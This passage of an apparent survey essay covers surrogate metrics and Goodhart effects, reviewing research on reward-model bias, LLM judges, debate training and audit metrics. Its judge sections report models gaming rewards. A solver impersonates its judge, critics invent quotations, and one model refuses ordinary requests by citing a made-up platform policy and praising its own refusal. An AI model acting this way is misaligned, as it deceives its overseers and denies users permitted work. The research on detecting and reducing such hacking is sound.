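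The designer needs a causal model of how posts affect moods to compute a path-specific objective, and such a model is hard to build outside a toy example. Ward and colleagues add that these objectives don't address echo chambers, which can form even if no agent is trying to create them.

### Reward models that ignore length and flattery

Developers often train language models on human preferences in two stages. Raters first compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour long or flattering answers, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores.

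Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw this as a causal graph with an arrow from a spurious factor, such as length, directly to the rater's choice. More data of the same kind does not remove the arrow, because the choices are biased. They want a reward model with counterfactual invariance, which would give an answer the same reward if its length were different and nothing else changed.

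Nobody can observe the same answer at another length, so Wang and colleagues enforce a weaker condition. They sort answers into bins by length and penalise the reward model when the distribution of rewards differs between bins. The unconditional version compares bins across all answers, while the conditional version compares bins separately within the answers that raters chose and within those they rejected.

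To test this on flattery, they built a small dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer with 80 percent probability and the rejected answer with 20 percent. They trained language models using each reward model and sampled 50 answers per test question. The figures below are the share of questions for which all 50 answers contained the phrase.

| Reward model | Questions with the phrase in every answer |
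|---|---|
| Standard | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

In the tests of length bias, models trained with either the conditional or the unconditional penalty beat the starting model more often than models trained with a standard reward model and an explicit length penalty did. The results for a third bias were mixed. Wang and colleagues altered datasets of reviews so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food, and then measured how much mentioning a concept distorted the model's classification of reviews as positive or negative. On restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the conditional penalty almost eliminated the bias and raised accuracy from 71 to 99 percent. On film reviews that mentioned acting, it reduced the bias but lowered accuracy from 72 to 61 percent. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on those film reviews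 to 86 percent but removed less of the bias.

Equal rewards across bins are necessary but not sufficient for the invariance Wang and colleagues want. The condition can also be too strict. If informative answers are longer and better, a correct reward model should on average give long answers higher rewards, which the penalty discourages. The penalty may then weaken the path from quality to the score along with the side channel.

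The method also requires someone to name the spurious factor in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their system, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and the reward depends only on the causal part. A separate component predicts the raters' choices from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make these predictions fail.

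Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with checkable final answers. The starting model got 66.9 percent right on average on test problems like those in training. Training with a standard reward model raised this to 67.8 percent, and CausalRM raised it to 74.0 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the best competing method. With another method, InfoRM, predicted reward and true accuracy diverged sharply, and accuracy fell to 48.0 percent. CausalRM's rewards also hardly varied with answer length. When the researchers added a stock phrase to the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset, CausalRM's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by 1.7 points, against 11.4 points for the standard model.

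These are good results, but the causal labels explain less of them than they appear to. By construction, anything that predicts the raters' choices belongs in the "causal" part, whether it is real quality or a phrase that merely sways the raters. The training procedure does not distinguish the two, so the resistance to the planted phrase needs another explanation, perhaps the limit that CausalRM places on how much information the "causal" part may carry. A language model that can no longer gain from one shortcut may also learn a different one.

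### Training against a judge

The clearest evidence of metric side channels comes from experiments in which one language model trains against the verdicts of another. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports one such experiment at Google DeepMind. A solver in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The judge stayed fixed during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

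This is the record graph, with correctness as Y and the judge's votes as S. In the basic setup, the reward kept rising on problems held out from training, while accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. The judge's verdicts also matched the truth less and less.

The solver began to include comments that impersonated the judge, and it used authoritative language or declared a problem flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The impersonating comments raise the score without making the answer more correct.

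Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same underlying model. Before the judge voted, the critic argued that the solution was wrong. If the solver received the reward r, the critic received 1 − r.

| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge and training on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. Without correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point. Some of the delay in gaming may come from slower learning, because the runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower and devoted only half of each batch to the solver, but slower learning alone would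 not obviously explain the higher peak.

In preliminary runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and restricting it to very short answers, the critic bluffed, often by inventing quotations from the solution. Allowing the solver a rebuttal then made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate.

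In a separate test, they trained critics with the correct answers. The critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but were slow to learn to convince the judge of what was true. It was easier to train a critic to persuade this judge regardless of the truth than to train it to persuade the judge of the truth. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, suggests that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. The evidence so far is from mathematics, where a judge can check a solution step by step. On questions of taste or value, a judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive answer from a good one.

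Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied tasks with no correct answers to check against. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. They then trained language models using the small judges' scores as the reward, and had the large judge evaluate the trained models.

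Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Most models trained on these judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from them, while their scores from the large judge rose at first and later fell. Making the small judge bigger only delayed the fall. Other small judges, trained on the large judge's reasoning, wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. Models trained on these judges kept improving according to the large judge as well, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rapidly.

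One of the most successful of these models had stopped answering requests. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, invented a platform policy that forbade such writing, and added an assessment that praised the refusal as correct. It did this in all of the more than 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues read. They rewrote the large judge's instructions to warn against the trick, but it still worked. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge (GPT-4.1), the model scored 89.6 percent, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent.

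The large judge is another reading of the answer's quality, Q, so the graph has arrows from Q to both judges. The fabricated policy also has arrows to both. Comparing two readings exposes a metric side channel only if the channel does not affect the second. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) accordingly treats a judge's score as a cheap reading to calibrate against a small sample of more trusted labels.

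The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict the failure. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the large judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9. Yet the large judge soon gave low scores to models trained on the 14-billion-parameter judge. Ordinary answers contain no invented policies, so agreement on them measures only how the judges respond to Q.

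### Giving equivalent content equal scores

An evaluator who knows which changes are cosmetic can design the evaluation to close a metric side channel. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) develops this idea for audits of recommender systems, which regulators in Britain and the European Union increasingly assess with numerical safety metrics. A platform can paraphrase a harmful post, or change its caption or thumbnail, so that an automated detector scores it as less harmful. This improves the audit result, but users see just as much harm.

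In Burnat and Davidson's scheme, the auditor publishes a list of which variants count as equivalent. "I hate women" and "I despise women", for example, belong to one class. A metric is manipulation invariant if it depends only on how much the platform shows from each class, not on which variants it picks. A metric that scores each variant directly is not manipulation invariant if two variants in a class have different scores. Their repair gives every variant the highest score in its class. Among all repairs that treat a class uniformly and never lower a variant's score, this one raises scores the least.

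The repair also puts a ceiling on harm. Let α be the lowest class score among the harmful classes, and H the harmful share of what the platform shows. Harmful content contributes at least αH to the average score, so

H ≤ average score ÷ α.

They tested it on an invented catalogue with four harmless items and three harmful ones. Each harmful item had an original version, which the detector scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and a disguised version, which it scored between 0.10 and 0.15. The simulated platform maximised its own benefit while keeping its average score within a limit.

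| Limit on the average score | Harmful share, variants scored directly | Harmful share, classes scored by their maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

With direct scoring, the platform passed the strictest of these audits while showing only disguised harmful content. With the repair, α is 0.85, so a limit of 0.20 guarantees that at most 23.5 percent of the content is harmful, whatever the platform does. Averaging the scores within each class would also make the metric manipulation-invariant, but the guaranteed maximum would be higher, at 42.1 percent.

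The guarantee covers only the variants on the published list, not new disguises that a platform invents. It is also useless for harm that the detector misses in every form. If the highest score in some harmful class is 0.05, a limit of 0.20 allows a harmful share of up to 4, and since a share cannot exceed 1, the limit has no effect. Errors in classifying variants matter more than their average rate suggests, because a platform can concentrate on the few variants that the auditor wrongly labelled harmless. Burnat and Davidson therefore want auditors to check each variant individually or publish a worst-case error rate for it.

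## Which actions the graph must cover

An auditor's list of equivalent posts protects only against the disguises on the list, and a causal graph has a similar limit. Leaving out the arrow from the treatment T to the outcome Y is a claim that no treatment in some set affects Y directly. The graph can be right for every treatment tried so far but wrong for the next one.

At the job-training centre, for example, records from before anyone phoned employers could not have shown the harm that phoning might do. An optimiser makes such surprises more likely because it searches for the action that raises the surrogate S most, and that action may be unlike anything in the data used to build the graph.

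### The assumption in full

Write A for the set of actions within reach of whoever, or whatever, is optimising S. The guarantee needs two things from this set:

- No action in A opens a path to the outcome around S. That is, Y(a, s) = Y(s) for every individual, every action a in A and every s.
- No action in A changes the response function m(s).

If the population stays the same and people do not affect one another, the second condition follows from the first. But an action can change who is in the population. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* warns that a surrogate that looks useful in one study may perform differently in a cohort with different baseline characteristics. In the earlier example, an early job lowers a student's later earnings by one unit and raises an apprentice's by three. With 60 percent students, m(1) is 0.6.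 A recruitment drive that raises the share of students to 80 percent lowers m(1) to −0.2. An early job now reduces later earnings on average, so the surrogate is misleading, even though each individual responds to an early job as before.

An action can also affect people it wasn't aimed at. Suppose an early job impresses later employers partly because it is rare. If a share p of a town's young people have one, it adds 2 − 1.5p units to the later earnings of each person who has it, so early jobs add p(2 − 1.5p) units to average earnings. At first p is one half. A small randomised pilot gives early jobs to a few more people, which barely changes p, and its estimate that each of them gains 1.25 units is correct.

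The town then offers the course to everyone, and p rises to 1. An evaluator extrapolating from the pilot would predict that average earnings rise by 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625. Instead, the average falls from 0.625 to 0.5, because the newly employed gain only 0.5 each and those who would have had early jobs anyway lose 0.75 each. The graph that was correct for the pilot is therefore wrong for the rollout of the same course.

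### Structure, function and randomness

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts such failures by which part of a causal diagram somebody got wrong. There are three kinds of error:

- Structure: the arrows are wrong. Researchers long suspected that amyloid plaques help to cause Alzheimer's disease and developed drugs against them, but the plaques may be only a symptom.
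- Function: the relationship along the arrows is wrong. Advice to keep small children away from allergens had the opposite of its intended effect, because the immune system needs exposure to learn which foods are safe.
- Randomness: the distribution of the random inputs is wrong. A planner who underestimates how often extreme accidents happen will prepare too little for the worst ones.

Full mediation is a claim about the graph's structure. It doesn't specify the shape of the function m(s) or the mix of students and apprentices, which can be treated as randomness. An evaluator who has ruled out every side channel can therefore still be wrong about either one.

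Mateusz also distinguishes three causes of error. In a learning failure, the diagram was already wrong when somebody learned it. In a transfer failure, it was right then but out of date by the time anyone acted on it. In a non-interference failure, the diagram would have stayed right if nobody had acted, but the action also had effects through "invisible side channels" that the diagram left out. The town's rollout is a non-interference failure, because the pilot's results would have stayed accurate without the rollout.

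As Mateusz concedes, no intervention on a variable can break a correct causal diagram. If one seems to, the diagram was missing something, which in the town's case was p. The rollout is a structural error in a diagram of one person's life, because the course affects a person's earnings through other people's jobs. If the diagram covers the whole town, with p as the surrogate, full mediation holds and the error is one of function, because average earnings rise with p only until p reaches two thirds.

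Manheim and Garrabrant's four Goodhart mechanisms also fit this scheme. Mateusz classes causal Goodhart as a structural error and extremal Goodhart as a functional one. In adversarial Goodhart, the environment changes between learning and acting. Regressional Goodhart is a metric side channel, because the intervention affects the measurement directly as well as through the target.

Under both the typology and the mediation requirement, an overlooked path can ruin a metric, but the typology counts such a path as one fault among several. The typology is more useful for explaining failures afterwards than for predicting them, because the person drawing the diagram doesn't know which arrow is missing.

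Pearl and Bareinboim, in *External Validity*, offer a way to record such doubts in advance. They study transportability, which concerns when causal effects found in experiments can be transferred to a new population where only observational studies are possible. Their selection diagrams are causal graphs that also show how the two populations differ. A surrogate must likewise remain informative about the outcome under new interventions, as well as under those that produced the data. If no confounder links S and Y, it is enough that S fully mediates the effect of every action in A on Y and that m(s) is stable.

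### Learning from a collection of past changes

Nobody can list every action in A, so an evaluator might check how well the metric has predicted the effects of past changes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) develops this approach for products built on language models. Its running example is a customer-support agent. An offline eval scores a sample of replies on whether each one resolves the customer's ticket correctly. The online outcome is whether the problem is really solved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days. Measuring that outcome requires an A/B test (a randomised comparison on live users), and the team wants to know which changes it can release without one.

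Schultzberg distinguishes unit-level from trial-level surrogacy. Unit-level surrogacy is Prentice's criterion applied to the individual users in one experiment. Trial-level surrogacy requires that, across a class of interventions, effects on S predict effects on Y, so each intervention is a single data point. A team usually cannot check even the unit-level condition, because the eval scores replies while the online metric measures what users do.

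Neither kind of surrogacy implies the other. To prove this, Schultzberg first constructs a set of interventions in which Y equals a slope times S, plus noise. The four interventions below are equally likely.

| Effect on S | Slope | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each intervention, the treatment affects Y only through S, and Prentice's criterion holds exactly. But an intervention that raises S by 2 is no more likely to help than one that raises it by 1, since each has a one-half chance of doing harm.

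In Schultzberg's example of the converse, each treatment adds the same amount to S and to Y, with separate noise in each. The effect on S therefore always equals the effect on Y, even though S has no influence on Y. Prentice's criterion still fails, because S is only a noisy sign of what the treatment did.

The table is consistent with the mediation requirement, because the four interventions have different response functions, which violates the condition that m(s) stay the same. Checking for mediation within one experiment at a time would miss this. The converse example departs from the requirement, because a metric that doesn't influence the outcome can still guide decisions if future changes resemble past ones.

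Schultzberg calls this resemblance the strongest assumption in his paper. It requires past interventions and the new one to be independent draws from the same population of changes. A change found by searching for the highest eval score is not such a draw. Even with ordinary revision, a team that keeps adjusting a change until it just clears the release threshold will have releases that cluster where the risk is highest.

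### Ship, test or kill

Under Schultzberg's rule, the team ships a change if the probability that it fails to help online is at most α, drops it if the probability that it helps is at most α, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

To calculate these probabilities, he assumes that true effects on the eval and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution across interventions. Given an observed eval effect x, the predicted online effect is

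μ_Y + β(x − μ_S),

where μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past interventions and β is the slope between them, flattened to allow for noise in x. Let σ be the standard deviation of the online effect around this prediction. The team ships when the prediction is at least zσ and kills when it is at most −zσ, with z = 1.28 for α = 10 percent.

In the support-agent example, the average change improves the eval by 0.5 percentage points and the online outcome by 0.05. Eval effects explain 60 percent of the variance in online effects, and the eval has a standard error of one point. This gives β ≈ 0.093 and σ ≈ 0.216. The team ships any change that gains at least 2.94 points on the eval and drops any that loses at least 3.02. It ships about 14 percent of changes, drops 6 percent and runs A/B tests on the remaining 80 percent. If eval effects explained only 30 percent of the variance, the threshold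 for shipping would rise to 4.84 points.

A team that estimates the relationship from its own records has to allow for noise in both measurements. In the example, the eval would appear from the raw data to explain 24 percent of the variance, when it actually explains 60 percent. Schultzberg corrects the estimate by subtracting the known measurement variances.

A different error does not shrink with more data, which only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Suppose a language model judge correctly labels 90 percent of the old system's good replies but only 87 percent of the new system's. With the example's other figures, a real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points. This is a metric side channel through the system's style.

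The rule also depends heavily on which changes are grouped into one class. Schultzberg simulated two classes of changes. In the class resembling prompt edits, the eval explained 72 percent of the variance in online effects. In the class resembling model swaps, it explained 2 percent. When he pooled them, the figure was 27 percent, which is accurate for neither class. He then fitted a rule to the pooled data that was meant to ensure that at most 5 percent of shipped changes would fail to help. When he applied it to the class resembling model swaps, 10.6 percent failed to help.

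Hidden differences between interventions do more damage. In another simulation, one in five interventions came from a hidden group whose link to the outcome was weaker and shifted. The estimate of the overall relationship was nearly right, but 26 percent of shipped changes failed to help, compared with a promised maximum of 10 percent. Past data can thus describe the average action in A accurately but provide little information about the highest-scoring actions.

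Schultzberg also ran the method on real experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, in which a media site randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. He used one intervention from each of 183 tests. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it showed what readers would get. The online outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

After correction for noise, the ratings explained 2.3 percent of the variance in effects on clicks. The fitted threshold for shipping was 134 points, but a headline can gain at most 100, so every change went to an A/B test. Noise would have hidden only about a third of the relationship, so imprecise measurement does not explain the weak result. The eval rewarded clarity, and a clear headline may give readers less reason to click. The result is therefore fair evidence that the rule prevents shipping on a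 weak eval, but it reveals little about how well a better-matched eval would do. Each of the ten classes of headline change also had only 9 to 27 interventions, too few to settle whether the eval worked within any class.

### Why drift becomes invisible

Once a team uses the rule, it ships the changes with the largest eval gains without an A/B test, so it doesn't measure their online effects. Schultzberg proves that A/B tests of the other changes cannot detect a failure confined to the untested ones. Any failure rate among those untested changes, from 0 to 100 percent, is consistent with exactly the same test results.

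He simulated a team that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period, true eval gains beyond 2 points began to lower the online outcome, as might happen if developers learned to please the judge at the users' expense. The distribution of eval effects stayed the same, so the team could not have detected this break by watching the scores. It kept shipping about 19 changes per period, and the share that failed to help rose from under 6 percent to 31 percent. A statistical monitor on the A/B-test results detected the break in only 1.7 percent of runs, even though noise in the eval meant that some of the affected changes were tested. When the team randomly tested 40 percent of the changes it would otherwise have shipped unchecked, the same monitor detected the break in 96 percent of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods.

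A graph that was right at launch can thus become wrong without any trace in the data the team still collects. The mediation requirement has the same weakness, because the condition it places on future actions can stop holding without warning.

### Closing one path can send the optimiser down another

Removing a known side channel changes which action scores best, and the new best action may use a path that was inactive before. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language models trained against reward models. It defines reward bias substitution as what happens when correcting one bias shifts optimisation to a correlated bias, with no gain in true reward.

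In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to earn high scores from a reward model. They subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) and compared three penalty strengths, including zero, with four training runs at each. The trained models also answered factual questions and stated how confident they were.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
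|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended questions fell. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so an evaluator who checked only length and MMLU would have seen a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor open-ended accuracy, so a graph based on those runs could reasonably have left out confidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty raised confidence because short answers leave less room for hedging and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

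The experiment shows that the penalty lowered accuracy, but not that it did so by raising confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points, and shorter answers might have lowered accuracy directly. Lamparth and colleagues classify a result as substitution when another unwanted feature changes and true reward fails to improve, whether or not the change in that feature caused the failure.

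Flattery did not change significantly in these runs, but it may still be a risk elsewhere. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A preference for short answers could therefore favour flattering ones.

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from this set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection. In their proof, they keep the answers, the reward model and the correction the same and vary only the language model at the start of training. Every audit score is identical, but the trained models range from better to worse. Even knowing the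 true reward of every audited answer doesn't help, because training moves the model to answers that weren't in the audit.

They tested the point on an existing method that removes the correlation between length and reward. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the method cut the average correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they used the corrected models to choose the best of several answers to math problems, accuracy with one of the five fell by 3.6 points.

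Lamparth and colleagues propose comparing the answers that models produce after training with and without the correction, and measuring true reward and every other suspect feature on both sets. None of the 30 published works on reducing bias that they reviewed had reported all of this. The proof that this remedy works assumes that the list of suspect features is complete. In practice, a clean result rules out substitution only among the measured features.

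This research supports requiring a graph to cover the actions an optimiser will find next. The developer gets assurance by measuring the outcomes of the actions the optimiser chooses, whereas the mediation requirement relies on arguing that no harmful path exists. Measuring outcomes works only if someone can observe the true reward, even if doing so is difficult.

### Features that the metric ignores

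Limited resources alone may push an optimiser towards a side channel. Neth examines this in *Against Proxy Optimization*, using a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). The model represents the state of the world as a list of features, each with a minimum value. True value depends on the features, but the proxy counts only some of them. Every feature draws on a limited supply of resources.

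If an optimiser converges on the state with the highest proxy score, every feature that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted feature slightly, use the freed resources to improve a feature that the proxy includes, and score higher.

Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. True value is x + y, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness reaches x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a substantial loss if the world began at x = y = 3, with a total of 6. If it began at x = y = 2, with a total of 4, the optimiser has made things slightly better, even though it destroyed all the beauty.

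Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called compactness to explain when proxies fail. It requires that, for any level of value, the states that are affordable and at least that good form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the features' minimum values. Neth objects that this guarantees harm only if some ignored feature can fall far enough. It also excludes any measure of value with a floor, although proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He puts forward two other conditions:

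- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest true value, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state.
- Actual Balance: some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the world worse off than it started.

In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point. Actual Balance holds when the world starts at x = y = 3 but not when it starts at x = y = 2.

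Full mediation rules out both conditions. In this model, it means true value depends only on the features the proxy counts. Reducing every ignored feature to its minimum would then not lower true value, and the resulting state would still be feasible. The best state would therefore not need any ignored feature above its minimum, and no such reduction would make the world worse than it is today.

Neth departs from the mediation requirement by arguing that a side channel is not enough to cause harm. Harm also depends on how much the ignored features contribute and on the world's initial state. He also gives a reason to doubt that A is free of side channels. When counted and ignored features compete for the same budget, raising the score will eventually mean taking from the ignored ones.

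The result describes only the long run, and it assumes that the optimiser can trade any feature for any other. Staff who can only teach, for example, might never reach the harmful state. Neth considers one remedy, which is to stop optimising when things start to get worse. This requires less knowledge than listing everything of value, but somebody still has to notice that true value is falling and work out whether the optimisation is the cause. The effects may also be delayed.

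### Optimisation as feedback control

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats when to stop optimising as a central question. It proposes modelling surrogate optimisation as a feedback control system like the Watt governor, which adjusts a steam engine's steam supply to match demand. Surrogate optimisation similarly tries to match improvements in S with improvements in Y, and it stops being useful when a proposed improvement in S no longer has a matching improvement in Y. On this view, analysts should study this matching rather than the correlation between S and Y.

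Correlation and matching can differ widely, as in the example of the town's early jobs. Suppose the share p of young people with early jobs rises from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. Average earnings rise at every step until p reaches 0.7, then fall from 0.665 to 0.64 at the last step. The correlation between p and average earnings across the eight observations is still 0.91. An analyst who relied on this correlation would recommend raising p further, although optimisation has already begun to do harm.

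The feedback view and the mediation requirement both concern the effects of interventions, and correlation alone is not enough to establish either. An evaluator must establish different things for each, because full mediation is a fixed property of a graph, while feedback unfolds over time. Weinberger (2025) argues in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that people often wrongly think feedback mechanisms hold their variables constant.

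Matching can fail under full mediation, as it does in the town once p passes two thirds. It can also hold despite a small side channel, as it did at the job-training centre when phoning did little direct harm. An evaluator who follows the feedback view can therefore use an imperfect metric as long as the improvements match, but has to keep observing Y to know when they stop matching. A team that ships its highest-scoring changes without testing them is no longer observing Y.

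## Which variables to count as the surrogate

An evaluator who keeps observing the outcome Y could use Y itself as the surrogate S. The treatment T then affects Y only "through" Y, so no side channel can exist. Full mediation is therefore easy to guarantee if the evaluator can pick any S, and it is informative about the world only when the choice of S is restricted.

### Mediation that holds by definition

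The whole state of the world just after treatment also mediates all of the treatment's effect on later outcomes. A drug that a patient took last month can affect survival next year only through what it has left behind today, in the body or elsewhere. If S records all of that, the drug has no direct effect on survival. In the arrhythmia trial, such an S would have included the drug's action on scarred heart muscle as well as the count of extra beats, so even flecainide would have affected survival only through S.

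Prentice's statistical criterion can hold even more trivially when S includes the treatment itself. Suppose S records whether a person has a job after one year and whether they took the course. Everyone with the same S then has the same treatment, so knowing the treatment cannot improve any prediction once S is known. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) exclude this case in *The Surrogate Index* by requiring overlap between the treated and the untreated at every value of S.

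Many surrogates predict the outcome partly because they are part of it. Athey and colleagues study a job-training programme whose outcome is average employment over 36 quarters. They point out that an analyst who used employment in all 36 quarters as surrogates would predict the outcome perfectly but would have to wait nine years to do so.

An informative S has to be available earlier than Y or be easier to measure, or the evaluator may as well measure Y. It also has to be much simpler than the full state of the world, so that someone can measure it and learn how Y depends on it. And it has to vary under the treatments being compared, or the evaluator can't use it to choose between them. The claim that a treatment affects Y only through such a simple, early variable can easily be false.

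### A language model's output

When a person asks a language model a question, the choice of model may affect them only through the reply. If another model had sent exactly the same text, the person would be no better or worse off. Here T is the choice of model, S is the full text of the reply and Y is how useful the reply turns out to be.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) builds an evaluation method on this structure for cases where users choose their own models. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries generously, so comparing models by their average ratings in usage logs means comparing different kinds of reader. To address this, the method combines a small experiment that assigns models at random with a simulator that reruns any model on stored prompts.

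Let X be the context that the model receives, including the prompt and any retrieved documents, and let U be the user's unobserved state. Let r(x, s) be the average outcome in the experiment when the reply to context x is s. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that

E[Y | do(T = t), X = x] = the average of r(x, S) over the replies S that model t gives to x.

This is the earlier formula for the average of m(S), with a separate response function for each context. The simulator supplies the distribution of S, and the experiment supplies r. The proof relies on five assumptions:

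- The experiment assigns models independently of U.
- The simulator produces replies with the same probabilities as the deployed model, and only replies that could also have occurred in the experiment for that context.
- Once the context, the reply and U are known, the outcome has the same distribution in the logs, in the experiment and after any intervention on the choice of model. This includes full mediation, because the model itself is not on the list.
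- Once the context and the model are known, the reply does not depend on U.
- To average over contexts, the experiment's contexts must come from the population that the evaluator cares about.

The fourth assumption rules out surrogate-outcome confounding. A user's hidden traits can influence a language model's reply only through the context. This makes the assumption much easier to defend here than in most medical or economic settings, but only for a single exchange. In a longer conversation, the user's hidden state influences the follow-up questions and therefore the later replies. Jin and Syrgkanis limit their result to single-round use for this reason.

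Even in a single exchange, the text may not fully mediate the model's effect on the outcome. The model may be slow or expensive, or the user may see its name and trust it more. An evaluator could add the waiting time, the price and the displayed name to S.

### What a single score leaves out

The full text of a reply is too complex to tabulate, so evaluators usually reduce it to a number. Suppose a reply to a computer problem is worth one unit if it contains a working fix and another unit if it warns the user to back up files first. The score R counts only the fix.

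| Model | Replies with a fix | Replies with a warning | Average R | Average Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 50% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| New | 80% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The new model scores better but has a worse outcome. The reply still mediates the whole effect, but the path from the model through the warning to the outcome does not pass through R. This path is a side channel relative to the score, though not relative to the full text.

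A score R = g(S) loses nothing that matters if any two replies with the same score are equally good for the user. For comparing average outcomes, it is enough that replies with the same score are equally good on average, meaning that m(s) depends on s only through g(s). A single number can meet this condition, because m(S) does. But to compute m(S), the evaluator must already know how good each reply is on average.

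Jin and Syrgkanis's experiments show what happens when a summary omits information that matters. One benchmark used real software bugs and a stored set of patches that AI agents had written for them. The reward combined whether a patch fixed the bug with its size, its locality and its focus on the issue. One method learned the reward from a compressed description of each patch, based on simple statistics. The other methods also used outcomes from the logs and worked from features of the full text. Regret is the reward lost by following a method's recommendations instead of picking the best agent for each bug.

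The compressed method's regret was 0.0039 lower than that of the better of two such rivals when the reward ignored whether the bug was fixed, but 0.0415 higher when fixing the bug had its full weight. The patch statistics explained 35 percent of the variation in the reward in the first case and only 8 percent in the second. In a second benchmark, on news summaries, the compressed method's regret averaged 78 percent above the best method's, compared with 9 percent for a method that used the same experimental outcomes with uncompressed text features.

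The patches, summaries and scores were real, but the researchers built the logs and experiments by resampling them, so the exact figures may not hold in live use. The coding result is still useful because the same summary of the same patches went from adequate to poor when only the definition of Y changed.

### Combining several surrogates

Economists also have to choose which variables to include in a surrogate. A school programme might raise later earnings through mathematics, language and social skills. Using only a mathematics score would leave language and social skills as side channels, while using all three measures might leave none. Chetty and Imai argue that a single mediator is unlikely to capture the whole causal pathway in most social science applications, although in biology a specific biomarker sometimes may.

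Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) first circulated the surrogate index, their method for combining such measures, in a working paper of the same title. The analyst needs an experiment that records T and S, and older records that contain S and Y. Both may also include characteristics X from before the treatment. The first step is to estimate from the old records

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The analyst then computes h(S, X) for everyone in the experiment. If the treatment was randomised, the predicted effect on Y is

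E[h(S, X) | T = 1] − E[h(S, X) | T = 0].

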